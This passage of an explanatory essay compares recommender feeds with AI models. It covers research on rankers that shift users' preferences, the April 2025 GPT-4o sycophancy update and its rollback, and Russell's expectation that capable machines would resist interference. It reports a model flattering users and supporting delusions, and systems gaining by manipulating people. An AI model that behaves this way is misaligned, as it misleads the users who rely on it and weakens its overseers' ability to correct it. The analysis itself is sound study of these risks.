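A/B testing at a platform resembles population-based training, though Krueger and colleagues did not study it. Engineers keep whichever version has the best metrics after days or weeks. In the two-video example, a version that happened to show conspiracy videos first would average 1.1 clicks per user instead of 1.0. The engineers would launch it without knowing that it got more clicks by changing users. Some platforms also optimized for more than the immediate response. YouTube credited a video with what people watched after it, and Facebook boosted posts that it expected to draw comments further down a chain of reshares.

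### Estimating the change before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a new ranker would change people before they launch it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to infer how their preferences changed.
2. Simulate how the same users' preferences would change under the new ranker.
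3. Simulate how they would change under a feed of random items, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.
4. Train the ranker to choose items that also score well by the users' original preferences and by those they would have developed under the random feed.

The researchers tested this on simulated users. The table shows scores for the items each ranker led users to choose. These scores come from the version of the test in which the researchers knew exactly how the users' preferences changed.

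| Ranker | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning ranker got 31% more engagement than the one-step ranker, but users with their original preferences would have found its items worthless. The penalty fixed this and reduced the planning ranker's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but Facebook rejected changes that would have lost much less. It may be fairer to compare the penalized ranker with the one-step ranker, since that is what most platforms have, and its engagement is only 8% lower.

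The experiment shows that the incentive can matter, but not that it does in practice. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some preferences easier to satisfy than others, so that a planning ranker would gain from moving users towards them. When they estimated users' preferences from records, as a company would have to, the method still ranked the penalized planner above the ordinary one, but it overrated the ordinary one.

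The method also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If a user discovers jazz through a recommender and comes to love it, a random feed might not have produced that change, so the penalty could discourage it too. Carroll and colleagues accept this and intend the comparison as a cautious warning sign, not a definition of harm.

### Have real feeds made people more predictable?

According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users' preferences, but feeds probably weren't doing so yet. Changing people is hard, so any gain from making them more predictable would probably be tiny compared with random variation and with the gain from matching posts to their existing tastes. Someone who finds a new YouTube channel and keeps watching it may have the same tastes as before and may just have learned that the channel exists.

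De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a system to plan ahead, remains largely experimental in recommenders. Spotify has applied it to podcasts to improve outcomes over weeks or months (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, 2023), and Facebook has experimented with it for notifications. But most of the ranking formulas that platforms have published or leaked score each post by its predicted responses, without planning ahead. Russell's mechanism is therefore a poor explanation of what feeds did in the 2010s, unless A/B tests brought the incentive back.

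*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reviewed the evidence that recommenders and users push each other towards extremes. It divided the process into three links: what people engage with affects what the feed shows, what the feed shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. It found evidence for each link in at least one setting, but the effects were often small, and no study had measured the whole loop in real users.

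Small effects matter a great deal here because they multiply. Suppose that a one-unit change in what people engage with changes what they see by 0.8 units, that each unit of this changes what they think by 0.2, and that each unit of that changes their engagement by 0.5. One trip around the loop then adds only 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08 units, and endless trips bring the total to

1 / (1 − 0.08) = 1.09

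The loop makes the original change only 9% larger. For a susceptible user with links of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the same formula gives 2.8, so the change nearly triples. These numbers are invented, but they show how a loop could be harmless for most people and serious for a few, a possibility the review also raises.

The later experiment on X came closer to testing a whole loop, since it measured changes in both opinions and followed accounts. But it did not test whether the new opinions caused the new follows, or whether anyone became more predictable. The review cites some evidence against the idea that extremists are predictable readers. In one study, visitors to sites with white supremacist content were twice as likely as Yahoo! News visitors to visit the New York Times site.

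Russell's broader point doesn't depend on this mechanism. Goodhart's law and publishers' adaptation to the new weights are enough to explain the trouble after Facebook's 2018 change.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

The closest later case involved a chat assistant. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the assistant started praising virtually any idea and that users had seen it support delusions and destructive plans. Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy.

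OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The company trains its models by scoring their answers on several weighted reward signals, much as a feed adds up weighted predictions. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

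OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its launch process.

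OpenAI corrected its model in less than a week. It finished the release on Friday, April 25, and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Facebook, by contrast, took about 32 months from the 2018 change to cut the weight on angry reactions to zero.

One reason for the difference is that anyone could see the flattery in a single answer and post a screenshot of it, while the harm from a feed shows up mainly in statistics that only the company has. OpenAI also had the previous model ready, and no publishers or political parties had yet built their work around the new one. In its account of the rollback, OpenAI doesn't mention losing any users or revenue, so the case doesn't show that it would make an expensive correction as quickly.

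By Winner's criteria, OpenAI's update began like drift. The company made it for narrow reasons, did not plan its effect and took no specific precaution against it. But the update never became established, because OpenAI had strong means of control and users objected within days. People who tried the update liked it, so a slightly less flattering version could have passed the same tests and drawn few complaints, and it might well have stayed in use.

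OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that please people briefly but that they later regret. But a longer horizon also gave the planning ranker its incentive to change people. Someone who has come to rely on an assistant's approval might report being satisfied for months. Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that any system trained on human feedback could score better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. The stakes are higher for an assistant than for many feeds because, as OpenAI noted, people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

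### Two readings of the case

Pessimists see feeds as a warning that proxies can fail without obvious signs and that revenue then discourages companies from fixing them. They can point to Facebook, where the main metrics looked fine and executives weighed fixes against how much they would reduce engagement. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Russell holds a similar view. He thinks researchers probably didn't intend these effects, but once an algorithm makes a lot of money, there is pressure not to change it.

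Optimists can reply that this was a fairly mild failure, most importantly because the software never resisted correction. The average effects on attitudes and well-being were mostly small, outsiders measured many of them, and companies reduced several of the harms, although some of those corrections only partly held. The Stanford researcher Michael Bernstein, quoted in Myers's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*, says that science can measure the gap between what people value and what feeds amplify, and use that measurement to narrow it.

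The optimists are right that the software can be changed, but companies may choose not to change it, as the pessimists argue. The companies' choices matter more for anyone trying to steer a system already in use, because the long delays at Facebook came from people who could have changed the ranking and chose not to.

### What carries over to more capable systems

Some features of the case should apply to more capable systems too:

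- Good test results can hide a bad objective. Tests of both feeds and GPT-4o relied on users' immediate reactions, which training also rewarded, so the tests shared the training's blind spot. A more capable system would probably find more ways to get those reactions without helping anyone.
- Small improvements can combine badly. Companies can't test every combination, since even 20 optional changes allow more than a million of them.
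- Commercial pressure delays repair. The pressure comes from customers, investors and rivals, so better software doesn't remove it.
- Switching a system off doesn't undo its effects. People on X kept their opinions after ranking stopped, and restoring the old GPT-4o did nothing for anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

Other features are much less likely to carry over:

- Feeds were easy to overrule because a ranker only produces scores and has no way to interfere with its operators. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to defend itself against interference, because interference could stop it from achieving that objective. The history of feeds is no evidence against this, since rankers could not have resisted anyway.
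- Facebook could remove the reward for anger by changing one number. A chat assistant's manner comes from training on many signals at once, and no single setting controls flattery. OpenAI had to replace the whole model to be rid of it.
- A ranker mostly chooses among posts that people have already made, while an assistant writes a new answer for each user. It can therefore tailor its influence much more closely, and outsiders have no shared set of posts to audit.
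- Users of a feed have few ways to explain what they want. Vendrov and Nixon proposed recommenders that would let people describe long-term goals, such as getting fit, in ordinary language. Chat assistants already make this possible, which is a real advantage over feeds, though a company can still train them to please people instead.
- Facebook had years to find and fix its mistakes because most of the damage built up slowly. A system that can run code or operate equipment could do something irreversible before anyone has collected a week of data.
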